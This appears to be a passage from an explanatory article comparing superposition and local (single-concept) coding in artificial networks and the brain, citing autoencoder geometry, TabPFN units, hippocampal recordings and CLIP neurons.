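*The Spotlight Resonance Method* suggests this count as a possible reason why some activation vectors in a trained ten-unit autoencoder avoided the axes. Such a layer has 20 aligned directions, enough for ten kinds of digit, but an autoencoder has to record much more about a picture than which digit it shows. The diagonals' extra capacity comes with more interference, because neighbouring diagonals in a ten-unit layer are only 37° apart, compared with 90° for neighbouring axes. Two opposite diagonals cancel completely if both are active.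 Bird presents the idea as speculation and concedes that it does little to explain the networks whose activation functions favoured many more directions than there were units.

Recent evidence does not yet show a simple rule for when a concept occupies a single unit. Longon and colleagues ask whether superposition distorts comparisons between networks, and report a "hidden alignment" that appears once they disentangle the features. If they are right, two networks can represent much the same features but divide them differently among their units. In the 2026 search of TabPFN, most units were not selective for any diagnosis. Many diagnoses are rare, so a plausible explanation is that diagnoses share units, but the search did not test this.

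The brain recordings from 2025 are just as mixed. Some neurons were tied to one person or place, but Franch and colleagues found a distributed code for spoken words in the hippocampus. Bowers's argument would predict selective neurons when people follow a story, because they have to keep several words in mind, but that argument concerns the cortex.

We can't tell whether a neuron takes part in superposition from the number of things that activate it. Bowers cites a word-recognition model that has one unit for each of about 30,000 words, and a unit in it still responds to roughly 50 words. The unit for "dog" responds most strongly to "dog", but also to "log", "fog" and "jog". Waydo and colleagues' estimate of 50 to 150 objects per neuron may reflect sharing among rare concepts, but neurons that each stand for one concept could also respond to that many objects.

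The relationship between the things a unit responds to is more informative. A local code with graded responses predicts that they will be similar or related, while superposition allows any combination of things that rarely occur together. The neuron that responds to Luke Skywalker and Yoda fits a local code better, and CLIP's unit for actors and velociraptors fits superposition better.
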